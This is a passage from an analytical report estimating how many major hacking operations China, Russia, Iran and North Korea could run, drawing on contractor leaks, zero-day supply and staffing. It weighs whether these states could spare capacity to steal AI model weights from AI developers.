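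After breaking into the religious organization's inboxes, i-Soon tried to sell the access to both ministries, and at least one agency responded with interest and further instructions. In other cases nobody was interested. For example, customers turned down an extract of data about NATO's secretary general, according to the BfV.

Unsold stolen data are good evidence that a contractor has spare capacity. If i-Soon's hackers were spending time stealing data that nobody would buy, the opportunity cost of giving them a paid job was close to zero.

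Another possible explanation is that there was enough demand but i-Soon was bad at meeting it. Its salespeople reported that customers were unhappy with the quality of its data, which made it hard to collect payment. In that case, the company still had people available, but they were worth less to the state than their number suggests.

Extra hackers also add little if no one has time to read what they steal. HarfangLab was struck by how many of i-Soon's products sort stolen documents and how few break into systems, and concluded that the industry's main problem was processing data. One product used machine learning to classify emails and work out who knew whom. HarfangLab inferred this problem from a sales catalog, and police forces might buy such software for other reasons. But the conclusion fits the Hainan case, in which the group was still recruiting Cambodian linguists the month it took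 the Mekong files.

### How fast a contractor can grow

Contractors can hire faster than the state. Defense One reported that almost none of the contracts in i-Soon's client table were marked secret, so the company could fill many jobs without waiting for security clearances. That advantage may be shrinking, because China responded to the leak by making data about government contracts a state secret.

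A Chinese contractor can apparently find as many trainees as it wants and still lack people who can break into a difficult target. i-Soon claimed that its training college had more than 3,000 students a year, about 30 times its workforce. They included university students, police and employees of other companies. The number comes from the company's own materials, and some of the courses were presumably short. The BfV found in the same leak that i-Soon struggled to recruit qualified staff.

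When a contractor hires an experienced hacker from a rival or from the army, it adds to its own capacity but not to the country's. i-Soon recruited from the same pool as NoSugarTech, a Chengdu startup that was both its supplier and its competitor, and i-Soon and another local firm had agreed not to poach each other's staff. The MSS and the PLA also compete for recruits. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Kozy, 2022) describes how the MSS won over a recruit whom the PLA had already approached, by offering better pay and no military dormitory.

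Four analysts and industry insiders told the Associated Press that top hackers were leaving China because of the weak economy and the state's growing control over the industry. This is a very small sample, and the most detailed comment came from an unnamed person.

### Chengdu 404, Knownsec and the rest of the market

i-Soon was not the best that China's private sector had to offer. Chengdu 404, a security company in the same city, had a stronger reputation. In 2020 US prosecutors charged several of its staff over intrusions at more than a hundred companies and other organizations. i-Soon's founders privately acknowledged the connection and suggested that they went drinking with some of the accused. The two firms did business together until 2023, when a dispute over software took them to court.

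The charges didn't close Chengdu 404. It was still advertising for engineers in 2024, though one of its researchers had by then sent i-Soon a résumé. Bernsen suspects that public accusations prompt some employees to leave for similar companies. If so, exposure moves capacity between companies without removing much of it. i-Soon seems to have carried on at first. Within weeks of the leak, Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) reported new server infrastructure for two hacking groups that it had linked to the company.

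The same study found that three groups, which security companies had tracked separately, were probably teams inside i-Soon. One of them, which Recorded Future calls RedHotel, was among the most active Chinese state hacking groups it knew of. i-Soon's victims came from at least 22 countries, and HarfangLab's list includes foreign ministries and telecom companies. A firm with a handful of capable hackers could evidently break into many governments.

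Knownsec, the subject of another leak, is much larger. According to Chinascope, it has over 900 employees, investment from Tencent and a research team called 404 Lab (no relation to Chengdu 404). More than 12,000 of its files reportedly appeared online in the fall of 2025. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* describes a firm that innovates publicly while secretly working for agencies such as the Ministry of Public Security. Hackread's *Chinese Tech Firm Leak Reportedly Exposes State Linked Hacking* mentions 95 gigabytes of stolen Indian immigration data.

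Knownsec weakens the case that Chinese contractors are all small and badly funded. It is weaker evidence of how many skilled hackers they employ, because the company also protects banks and internet firms, and most of its 900 people may do ordinary security work. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes a separate organization inside the company that serves the military and the security ministries, but DomainTools' analysts worked from only 65 images of documents. An early assessment, Risky Business' *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, judged the material rather benign compared with i-Soon's. Samples showed reconnaissance of networks in 28 countries, which falls well short of breaking into them.

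The total number of such firms is unknown. In *The hidden network*, Malachiński mapped more than 300 entities in China's hacking system, but they include ministries, military units and universities. i-Soon's tables list over a hundred local firms, many of which may only have bought software. Some companies are fronts rather than contractors. Malachiński found 13 of these around the Hainan group, with similar names and shared addresses or founders. They might all represent a single team of state employees.

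### Russia: criminals on call

Russia has contractors too, but its distinctive source of extra capacity is criminal hackers. In *Unpacking Russia's cyber nesting doll*, Sherman (2025) describes a kind of social contract under which they may operate if they attack mainly foreign targets, stay out of the Kremlin's way and help when officials ask. The FSB sometimes hires these hackers for a particular operation and pays them according to the targets they get into.

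The best-known example is the theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts, which began in 2014. In 2017, US prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing and paying two criminal hackers, one of whom allegedly also used the stolen access for his own frauds. Few people took part, and the state didn't have to train the hackers or support them between jobs.

Officials don't always have to pay for help. Sherman notes that the state can also pressure people and companies with no ties to it into helping. This could produce a skilled hacker within days, which no budget could guarantee. But threats are less likely to hold a team of specialists together for the year or more that a hard operation might take.

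Criminals are also unreliable partners. Ransomware groups, which lock up victims' data and demand payment, can be prolific for months and then collapse in an internal quarrel. One security office can arrest a hacker whom another protects. Working with criminals takes officers' time too. In Sherman's example, a state hacker who spends a day on a Ukrainian energy company can't spend that day arranging to work with a ransomware group.

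NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software company, contributed to Russian hacking by developing tools for state operators to use. In March 2023 a group of newspapers published leaked documents about its work for the military and intelligence services. The company had about 120 employees, roughly half of them developers. They designed systems to store information about weaknesses in foreign networks, to monitor and control internet traffic, and to train operators for attacks on infrastructure.

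Such tools could let each GRU or FSB hacker do more in a year. Mandiant, which examined the files with the newspapers, couldn't establish whether the services had used the tools. Russia may find it harder to hire such developers now, because many technology workers left the country after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

### Iran: new names for the same people

Much of Iran's contracting takes place among people and companies tied to the Revolutionary Guards. Recorded Future's *Leaks and Revelations* (2024) traced most of the known cyber contractors to four Guards organizations and found the same people on the boards of several companies. One dissident source reported that the head of one contractor, the Kavosh Center, was an enlisted member of the Guards. Recorded Future cautions that such sources often conflict and that it couldn't confirm many of their claims.

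The intelligence ministry has also used companies. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned Rana Intelligence Computing, which it called a front for the ministry, and 45 people connected to the company, including managers, programmers and hackers.

A front company hides state hackers without adding to their number. Iranian fronts also change names often. Emen Net Pasargad, which US officials linked to interference in the 2020 presidential election, reportedly went into liquidation in August 2023, two months after Mahak Rayan Afraz, another Revolutionary Guards contractor, did. Recorded Future expects such companies to reappear under other names, so counting each new name as a new contractor would overstate growth.

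Sanctions may still reduce what these companies can do. Recorded Future thinks US charges probably make it harder for them to recruit skilled people openly. An engineer who might want to work abroad has a good reason to turn down a firm on a sanctions list. That would lower the quality of Iran's contractors more than their number.

Supposed volunteers present the same counting problem, because their attacks can turn out to be the state's own work. In late 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers posed as activists angry about Gaza and compromised at least 75 industrial devices, 34 of them in the US water and wastewater sector. The US Treasury then sanctioned six Revolutionary Guards officials for directing the operation, as CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* recounts.

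Other groups do seem to add people quickly. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, researchers collected more than 250,000 Telegram messages from over 178 activist and proxy groups. The groups mobilized as the air strikes began and shared tools and targets. Most of the attacks they claimed were simple, such as knocking websites offline or defacing them. Iran can evidently get a surge of low-skilled hacking within days at very little cost, but this doesn't suggest that it can get a hundred experts in the same way.

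### North Korea: no one to hire at home

North Korea has almost no private market for hacking, so the state has no domestic companies from which to buy extra operations. It picks talented students, trains them and assigns them to units. To expand, it has to train more people, move them from other work or deal with foreign criminals. Moving people is quicker than training them, but it leaves fewer programmers for other work.

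North Korea's IT workers are the closest thing it has to a reserve of hacking capacity. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that their remote jobs brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. That is the same order of magnitude as the country's entire cyber budget, as alleged by a defector in 2015, though nobody outside the regime knows how much of the money goes to hacking.

Some of these workers also have access that a hacker would want, because an employee already has a login, a company laptop and colleagues who answer questions. One well-placed IT worker could be more useful than several extra hackers for an intrusion that depends on getting inside. But the regime can't freely choose where to place its workers, because it gets access only to the companies they manage to fool.

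Using a worker's access for hacking also has an opportunity cost. In one case, an Arizona woman helped IT workers get jobs at about 300 American companies. The jobs brought in some $17 million, or about $57,000 per company. A worker who lets hackers in will probably lose the job once the company notices, so the regime gives up roughly that much future income if the placement is typical. A cryptocurrency theft would easily repay the loss, and the secrets of a valuable technology company might too, but a routine espionage target might not.

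### Ordinary work and hard targets

In China, more money almost certainly buys more ordinary hacking within weeks or months. The contractor i-Soon had idle capacity and low prices, and its customers could choose among many rivals. "They will hire whoever can get the job done," the analyst Mei Danowski told the Associated Press. When i-Soon went after the British foreign ministry, it found that another contractor had already taken that target.

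The evidence suggests that contractors add less capacity against hard targets. In October 2017, i-Soon employees tried and failed to get into more than a hundred email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The following year, a former employee failed to break into the US Department of Commerce, partly because one of its agencies required more than a password to log in. These are only two attempts, and prosecutors had no reason to list every success. Still, a hacker capable of a state's most difficult work should be able to get past ordinary precautions.

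i-Soon's roughly 100 employees and $9.7 million in revenue nearly matched a standard state operation (OC4) on RAND's scale. But if each of its three intrusion teams had four or five capable hackers, as the engineer's complaint might suggest, it had only 12 to 15 in total, much closer to the ten experienced professionals of the level below. They were also working for dozens of customers at once. At i-Soon's prices, an OC4 budget of $10 million would have bought between 133 and 1,000 inboxes, but it would not have made the rest of the staff experts.

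i-Soon's work may have been poor because its customers paid so little. A police bureau that pays $40,000 can't expect a contractor's best hackers. The MSS could offer a hundred times as much for a single target, and a company like Chengdu 404 or Knownsec might then assign its best people. None of the known i-Soon contracts comes close to that size, so nobody outside China can say how contractors would respond. A large enough offer would surely attract some experts, but in the first year many of them would probably come from other firms or the state's own projects, because training new experts takes longer than that, even with higher pay.

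Contractors can also help with hard targets by giving the MSS's own experts more time for them. They can do the simpler stages of a difficult operation, or take over the routine surveillance of dissidents. Kozy describes an intrusion in Europe in which the MSS paid contractors to get into the victim's network and then had its own officers take over. The gain depends on how much simple work the experts were doing before. It could be large if an agency's best people had been reading exiles' email, and almost nothing if the agency had already contracted that work out.

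Russia can probably add skilled people fastest, since its criminals already know how to break into companies and officials can summon them, but it is less clear that they would stay on one difficult target for a year. Iran can gather many people in days but may struggle to hire specialists, and North Korea has to train nearly everyone it adds. For all four states, the usefulness of outside help against an AI developer depends heavily on whether the developer is as easy to steal from as a provincial ministry or as hard as an intelligence agency.

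## How many major operations can a state run in a year?

RAND believes the top cyber-capable nations can run more than a hundred standard state operations (OC4) a year. Each operation takes about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, so a hundred would take about 10,000 person-years and up to $1 billion. If China had 175,000 hackers, a hundred operations would occupy fewer than 6 percent of them.

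An OC4 operation occupies 100 people for about a year, so dividing a country's headcount by 100 gives the number of such operations it could staff at once, if everyone counted were fully usable and did nothing else. For a top-priority state operation (OC5), the divisor is 1,000.

| Headcount | OC4 operations at once | OC5 operations at once |
|---|---|---|
| China, 175,000 | 1,750 | 175 |
| China, 40,000 (lowest estimate from the FBI's ratio) | 400 | 40 |
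| North Korea, 8,400 with support staff | 84 | 8 |
| North Korea, 1,700 to 3,300 hackers in the strict sense | 17 to 33 | 1 to 3 |
| Iran, "thousands", taken as 2,000 to 9,000 | 20 to 90 | 2 to 9 |
| US Cyber Mission Force, 6,200, about half on defensive teams | 62 | 6 |

Russia is missing because there is no credible total for it. It would need 10,000 people to run a hundred OC4 operations at once.

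China almost certainly doesn't run 1,750 OC4 operations a year. At $10 million each, they would cost $17.5 billion, nearly five times what the US Department of Defense set aside for cyber operations in 2020. The figures of 175,000 hackers and "more than 100" operations come from the same RAND study. The second is a minimum, so it doesn't strictly contradict 1,750, but a gap of more than seventeen to one needs an explanation.

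Part of the explanation is probably that the count includes many people who couldn't do this work. At the contractor i-Soon, perhaps 12 to 15 of about 100 employees were capable hackers. If that share held for all 175,000, China would have 21,000 to 26,000 capable hackers, enough for 210 to 260 operations. This correction is crude because an OC4 team also needs people who aren't hackers. Many capable hackers also spend their time on smaller jobs, such as reading exiles' email for a provincial police force.

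Total staff could limit how many operations North Korea runs. Even on the broadest count, it has too few people for a hundred OC4 operations, and running 84 would leave nobody to steal money. In China, the limit must be something other than total staff.

### The 231 operations of 2011

The United States has never published a count of its hacking operations, but a classified intelligence budget leaked by Edward Snowden shows that its spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011 (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013, *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, Washington Post). Nearly three-quarters were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included Iran, Russia, China and North Korea, as well as activities such as nuclear proliferation.

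The 231 isn't directly comparable with RAND's "more than 100" because the two figures measure different things. US agencies defined an offensive operation as one meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data, computers or networks. They classed ordinary spying as "exploitation", so the 231 probably excludes most of it. Most offensive operations had modest immediate effects, such as slowing a connection or scrambling a calculation.

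The average operation must also have been much smaller than OC4. At 100 people each, 231 operations would have needed 23,100 people, but GENIE, the main American project for breaking into foreign networks, had a staff of 1,870. At $10 million each, the operations would have cost $2.3 billion, more than twice the $1.02 billion cyber operations budget of the NSA's program two years later. The CIA and the military had their own hackers, but they could hardly have made up the whole difference.

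GENIE, one of the world's best-funded hacking programs, had access to far more machines than its staff could use. In 2011 it had covert software running on 68,975 foreign machines but made full use of only 8,448 of them (12 percent), or about 4.5 for each member of staff. According to Gellman and Nakashima, the need for human operators had limited the number of machines until the NSA built an automated system to manage more of them.

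Public counts of Chinese and Russian operations are much lower. *Here to stay*, by MERICS (a Berlin think tank that studies China), cites a European database that attributes 240 cyberattacks between 2005 and 2023 to China and 158 to Russia, or about 13 and 8 a year. If RAND's estimate of a hundred or more is right, outsiders learn of about one in eight at best. RAND's interviewees also thought that most such attacks stay secret.

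The same database gives another reason to doubt that the number of operations rises in proportion to headcount. If it did, and China had 175,000 hackers, Russia would have about 115,000. Nothing in the public record suggests a Russian force close to that size.

### Why most states never get this far

Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* tries to explain why many states have a cyber command but few can do much with it. He considers people a command's most important resource. He says that besides operators and developers, it needs testers, system administrators, strategists, linguists, lawyers and people who open accounts or buy tools. When US Cyber Command targeted the Islamic State's use of the internet in 2016, for example, lawyers helped write the mission checklist and the authorization process.

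Smeets also thinks people underrate infrastructure. The servers and web addresses for a particular operation can be fairly cheap. A Russian group spent a little over $95,000 on the ones it used against people involved in the 2016 US election, which is less than 1 percent of an OC4 budget. The larger expense comes earlier, in training grounds, databases of possible targets, and places to test tools against copies of a victim's systems. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is surely harder to know what a tool will run into than to find a flaw.

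Few states clear these hurdles. Carnegie Endowment's *Why States Struggle to Develop a Military Cyber-Force* (2022), the announcement of a discussion with Smeets, notes that only a few carry out the most significant operations. Even Russia struggled to turn its hacking into battlefield victories in Ukraine. Nakayama's 2023 review of Smeets's book, *No shortcuts*, lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the few active countries.

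China, Russia, North Korea and Iran have therefore already made much of the investment that Smeets describes. His argument is better at explaining why most countries run almost no serious operations than at explaining where China's limit lies. It also concerns military commands, which often have to produce an effect at a particular moment, whereas a spy agency can usually wait for a better opportunity.

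### Exploit developers and zero-days

The scarcest people on Smeets's list are probably those who turn software flaws into working exploits. The most prized exploits use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. For *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people from government, industry and research. They told her that a zero-day exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s. Thousands of people worldwide can probably do this work, but the number who could learn to do it well is only in the low hundreds.

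If each of a hundred OC4 operations needed one new zero-day exploit, developing the exploits would take 50 to 150 person-years, a tiny part of the 10,000 needed for the operations as a whole. But that work would occupy 50 to 150 top developers for a year, out of perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Breaking into a well-defended system often takes several exploits in combination, so the true demand could be a few times higher. On these assumptions, China would run out of top developers long before it ran out of other staff.

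More money wouldn't fix this quickly. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that new graduates need at least another year of training before they can produce anything a government would buy, and that most researchers leave the field within a decade. Developers also specialize in particular products, so an expert on one phone's software can't easily switch to attacking a company's servers. However, her sources know the Western market best, and China may train people faster.

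In *From World Champions to State Assets*, Benincasa (2024) examined China's supply of top researchers, partly in answer to the FBI director's 50-to-1 claim. Chinese researchers found 27 percent of the flaws reported worldwide from 2017 to 2023 through programs that pay for reports of flaws in Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft products, and a handful of individuals found many of them.

One of them, Yuki Chen, left the security company Qihoo 360 in 2020 to help found Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo's reports to Microsoft fell sharply and Cyber Kunlun's rose. From 2021 to 2023, Cyber Kunlun made over 40 percent of all Chinese reports to Microsoft, and Chen made over 60 percent of the company's, or at least about a quarter of the Chinese total. Public reports leave out people who work only in secret, and a count of flaws ignores how useful each one is. Still, if one person's change of job shows up in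 national figures, the field doesn't have thousands of equally good people.

Assuming one new exploit per operation underestimates how many operations a state can run, though, because many operators can use the same exploit. Benincasa describes a system in which elite researchers find the flaws, government agencies collect them and contracted hackers use them. The researchers don't have to take part in any operation or be willing to do so.

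### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that do business there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, so the state often learns of a flaw before the maker has fixed it. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry has to share these reports with the police ministry and a national emergency response center, whose partners include the Beijing office of an MSS bureau.

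Regulators soon enforced the rule. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in software that millions of people use and reported it to the software's maker. The government suspended a partnership with Alibaba because the company had not told it about the flaw and, according to Benincasa, also fined the company.

The MSS also has its own supply of flaws. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 security companies provide them to a database the ministry runs. The companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. That is about one critical flaw a year for every eight researchers. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the MSS conducts espionage using flaws submitted to the government.

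Critical flaws can't be matched one to one with operations, so 141 of them a year may not be enough for a hundred OC4 operations. Some are in products that no interesting target uses, and others are too unreliable to exploit. They also expire when companies fix their software, and Cary and Del Rosso compare them to raspberries, which go bad fast. Turning each flaw into an exploit is the slow part.

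So far, the number of zero-days that investigators catch Chinese groups using hasn't risen steadily. Microsoft saw an increase in the rule's first year and thought the rule was a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso warned against reading a trend into less than a year of data. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google linked 12 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2023 and at least 10 in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Either the rule has added less than its critics feared or the groups have become better at hiding.

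Google found 90 zero-days in use worldwide in 2025 and attributed 42 of them. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that companies selling spyware used or probably used 18, and state espionage groups 15. At least 10 of those 15 were linked to China, which leaves at most about five for Russia, the United Arab Emirates and all other states. Google linked none to North Korea in 2025, down from five in 2024.

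These counts include only exploits that someone detected, and more than half have no known user, so the ranking is more reliable than the totals. China has led the ranking for nearly a decade. North Korea's zero probably reflects different methods or better concealment rather than inactivity.

### Operations without zero-days

Most intrusions don't need a zero-day, so the detection of ten in a year is compatible with a hundred or more major Chinese operations. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference that "persistence and focus will get you in" to any large network without zero-days. Smeets adds that known flaws can work just as well against an organization that is slow to update its software.

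The American stockpile seems to have been modest too. A study by Jason Healey of Columbia University, cited by Smeets, estimated that the US government kept dozens of zero-days a year in 2015 and 2016. In 2013 the NSA budgeted $25.1 million to buy flaws from private sellers. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a single flaw can now cost a government $750,000 to $1 million. At those prices the 2013 budget would buy 25 to 33 flaws, though it presumably bought more at the time because prices have risen.

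Some zero-days are also much cheaper than others. Chinese groups concentrate on equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as firewalls. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) reports, based on public price lists, that exploits for such equipment sell for far less than other exploits. A Chinese group can therefore use several zero-days a year while taking little time from the developers who can break into the newest phones.

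A state can also increase its supply of software flaws by hacking. In a 2025 campaign that Google linked to Chinese spies, hackers went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues think the hackers could search that code for new flaws. If so, the time operators spent on that campaign would save exploit developers time the next year.

DeSombre Bernsen expects that any intelligence service will need zero-days or other custom tools to get into a valuable, hard-to-reach system. A shortage of top developers would therefore limit a state's attacks on these systems far more than its attacks on poorly defended ministries.

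### Making use of stolen material

An operation that succeeds technically can still be worthless if nobody understands the results. The staff Smeets lists include analysts who process data during and after an operation, and others who know the country, culture or organization under attack. The Hainan group was short of linguists, and the NSA has also had trouble keeping up with what it collects. In 2013 the NSA was finishing a huge data center in Utah and planning a second one in Maryland.

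States can probably relieve a shortage of translators faster than a shortage of exploit developers. People who can apply stolen industrial secrets are harder to find, since an engineer has to understand the design and have a factory that can build it.

The weights of an AI model are unusual because a thief can use them without reading them. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the basic structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A leading model takes up terabytes, as did the documents that the Shanghai unit described by Mandiant took from one victim. But a small team of engineers could use the model, whereas reading that many documents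 would take a large staff.

Stolen training methods are less convenient. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, so a thief needs AI experts to recognize what matters and put it into practice. The reward could be large, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a one-year lead in methods is worth almost as much as having three times as many chips. China has many engineers who could use such material, and North Korea presumably has far fewer.

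A shortage of analysts therefore protects AI developers less than it protects most other targets. An intelligence service with a backlog of unread diplomatic cables could still make good use of a stolen model the same week.

### Approval and the fear of exposure

States can formally require leaders to approve operations. Under a directive of October 2012, the US president had to approve any military operation that would disrupt, destroy or even manipulate computers. Military hackers complained, partly because the rule largely exempted the intelligence agencies. The first Trump administration then let the defense secretary approve such operations, so the military could act more freely without needing more staff, though other agencies still reviewed the operations.

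Fear of exposure also adds work to each operation. DeSombre Bernsen found that US agencies often demand extensive testing, because an exploit that fails may leave traces. Meanwhile, the software's maker might find and fix the flaw. *No Shortcuts*, American University's review of Smeets's book, summarizes his view that states with stronger legal and political constraints tend to prefer operations tailored to one target. Tailoring takes time, so the same staff can carry out fewer operations.

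China seems to worry less about getting caught. After Mandiant exposed the Shanghai unit in 2013, Chinese security officials were alarmed at first, but many soon saw that publicity did them little lasting harm. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that the managers of such operations face few real consequences when they are caught. They reuse equipment and accept methods that are easier to detect, which lets them do more with the same people. But a company that embarrassed the whole intelligence system might well suffer for it, and researchers told her that the state keeps its most sensitive work in-house.

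### The cost of one more operation

One of RAND's examples shows how much a state can save by reusing its tools. An exploit for Google's Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A newcomer would have to pay the operation's full cost, which consists of the exploit, servers, training and staff. A state that already has the exploit pays only the marginal cost, or what one more operation adds to its spending.

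Attacking an additional target can cost far less than attacking the first. Suppose a service has used a $500,000 exploit against ten targets. Attacking an eleventh takes some operators' time and carries a risk that the victim will discover the exploit and the software's maker will fix the flaw. If the chance of that is 5 percent, the expected loss is $25,000. The delay in getting a replacement might do more harm than the financial loss.

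The hundred people in RAND's OC4 category start with vast infrastructure, so much of this investment has already been made, and the $1 billion for a hundred operations excludes the cost of building the program. The $1 billion is also a maximum, since each operation costs up to $10 million. A state that already had a foothold near its target could spend much less.

This badly weakens the argument that states such as China are too busy to attack a given company, at least where the company is defended poorly enough for an ordinary operation to succeed. Adding one more victim may take an operator a few days, and the best other use of those days may not be worth much. GENIE controlled about 60,000 machines that it didn't fully use, and it could have exploited any of them without breaking in again.

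Operators' time is still limited, which is why GENIE left most of its compromised machines alone. But this shortage mostly affects which victims get close attention, and does much less to limit how many victims there are.

### Why top-priority operations stay rare

Reuse saves less as operations become more ambitious. RAND describes OC5 operations as complex, risky and dependent on dedicated teams that tailor their research to one organization. Much of that work is useless against anyone else, so each additional operation costs nearly as much as one started from scratch. RAND concludes that even the most advanced states carry out such operations infrequently.

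Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, shows why. The United States and Israel reportedly built it for one kind of target. According to Smeets, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic gathered intelligence that the two countries used to update it. Neither the mole's access nor most of what he learned would have helped against a Russian bank. In 2013 experts knew of no other American cyberattack that had done comparable physical damage, although US agencies had carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011 alone.

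The supply of top exploit developers may be the tightest limit. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation had to be first-rate exploit developers. If there are 300 such developers in the world and China has 27 percent of them, matching its share of reported flaws, it has about 80. That is enough for four OC5 operations at once, compared with the 175 that its assumed total headcount would allow.

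The 2 percent and the 300 are guesses, and the share of reported flaws only roughly indicates the share of people. But the result is close to RAND's "handful", and China would need 3,500 such developers to reach 175 operations. If it were already running four, it would have to pull twenty of its best people off one of them to start a fifth against an AI developer.

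## What are these programs already assigned to do?

When a state assigns twenty exploit developers or a hundred operators to attack an AI developer, it gives up whatever they would otherwise have achieved. In all four countries, the hackers work for several organizations with separate missions, so leaders can't treat them as a single pool. Some teams already steal technology and would only have to change targets. Others read exiles' email or bring in much of their government's foreign currency, and reassigning them would sacrifice work their superiors value.

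### China

China splits the work among three main organizations, John Chen (2022), an analyst at the research firm Exovera, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The police guard networks inside China, investigate internet crime and remove material that the Communist Party considers harmful. The MSS spies on foreign governments, companies and dissidents through its provincial departments, and its 13th Bureau supplies them with people who test systems and build tools. The PLA trains to fight wars, but its reconnaissance units also spy on defense, media and telephone companies in peacetime.

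The PLA's wartime mission probably explains why Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, has been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021. Its victims on Guam and the US mainland include utilities, ports, transport companies and government offices (Bamber and Shelley, 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*). In 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Most analysts take that crisis to mean a war over Taiwan, in which the US bases on Guam would be very important.

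This kind of access takes constant work, because the group has to break in again whenever a victim finds the intruders or replaces its equipment. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has reached hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. After a US crackdown, it built a new hidden network to operate from. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation and cites sources who said that it had also affected Energy Department facilities. If the group's staff spent a year on an AI developer instead, China would lose some of its access and might not have regained it by the time a war began.

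China's leaders would hardly accept that loss if they thought a war over Taiwan was likely within five years, but they might if they thought war was remote. The access may also be useful without a war. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China built its hacking apparatus partly to gain leverage in peacetime. China has clearly not finished this task, since US authorities disrupted a years-long Chinese-backed campaign against major industries and federal agencies in August 2026 (Jones 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*).

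China's top leaders would probably decide whether to move these people. PLA instructors write that only the highest civilian leaders should order cyberattacks meant to cripple another country. Chen infers that the PLA carries out its more sensitive missions against infrastructure only on Xi Jinping's orders. The PLA's part-time cyber militias could in theory fill in for its regular hackers, but they lack talent and have struggled in larger exercises.

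Salt Typhoon is a separate campaign against telephone companies. By December 2024 the White House had counted nine American companies among its victims. US agencies said the hackers had taken customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan for its direct involvement and said the MSS had strong ties to it. Access to a single phone company can reveal whom millions of people talk to, including foreign officials and the spies trying to recruit Chinese officials. The MSS would lose a lot of intelligence by neglecting such a source, and the hackers who can break into a large phone company are the ones it would want to use against an AI developer.

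Surveillance of dissidents and minorities is very different, because it occupies many people but few experts. It is also a high political priority. The first two of the nine tasks in China's 2016 cyberspace strategy, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission summarizes them, include opposing any attempt to subvert the regime and punishing separatism. The party would be reluctant to drop this work, and doing so would help an AI operation little, because a hacker who reads Uyghur emigrants' email for a prefecture's police can't simply start breaking into a well-defended company.

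Theft of AI models fits best with the MSS's commercial espionage, which the Commission says China carries out "at industrial scale". On a single day the Hainan group was working on river politics, underwater acoustics and an aircraft manufacturer. Such a team could add an AI company to its list without a new mandate. A sensible manager would drop the least valuable existing target, perhaps aircraft parts or inside information on a rail contract. Some Chinese firm would go without the stolen files, but few such files can be worth as much to the country as a leading AI model.

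That calculation covers only the operators' time. China's provincial teams also rely partly on the same central supply of tools. Even if operators in Hainan had time to spare, attacking a difficult AI target could use up exploits that the MSS had planned to use against a foreign ministry.

Provincial and city bureaus also have their own targets and budgets, though nobody outside China knows how large the budgets are. The MSS's Hainan branch had its own front company, and individual police bureaus signed contracts with i-Soon for data that mattered locally. These local commitments make the program less flexible than its size suggests, since a police chief in Xinjiang gains nothing if his contractor steals an AI model instead. Beijing would have to outbid him for the contractor or order him to give it up.

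Local interests can also favor attacks on AI developers. Zhejiang province is home to Alibaba and the AI company DeepSeek. Its state security department might well steal a foreign model to help them without waiting for instructions, much as the Hainan branch served institutes that design submarines.

### North Korea

North Korea's hackers have to earn foreign currency. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a campaign called TraderTraitor, a name investigators also use for the group behind it. The FBI (2024) had already blamed the same group for taking $308 million from a Japanese exchange.

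Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korea stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51 percent more than in 2024 (Crowdfund Insider, *North Korea Drives $2B Crypto Theft Year, Pushing All-Time Total to $6.75B*). That was about 59 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). The US State Department also put the total at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, 2026, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*).

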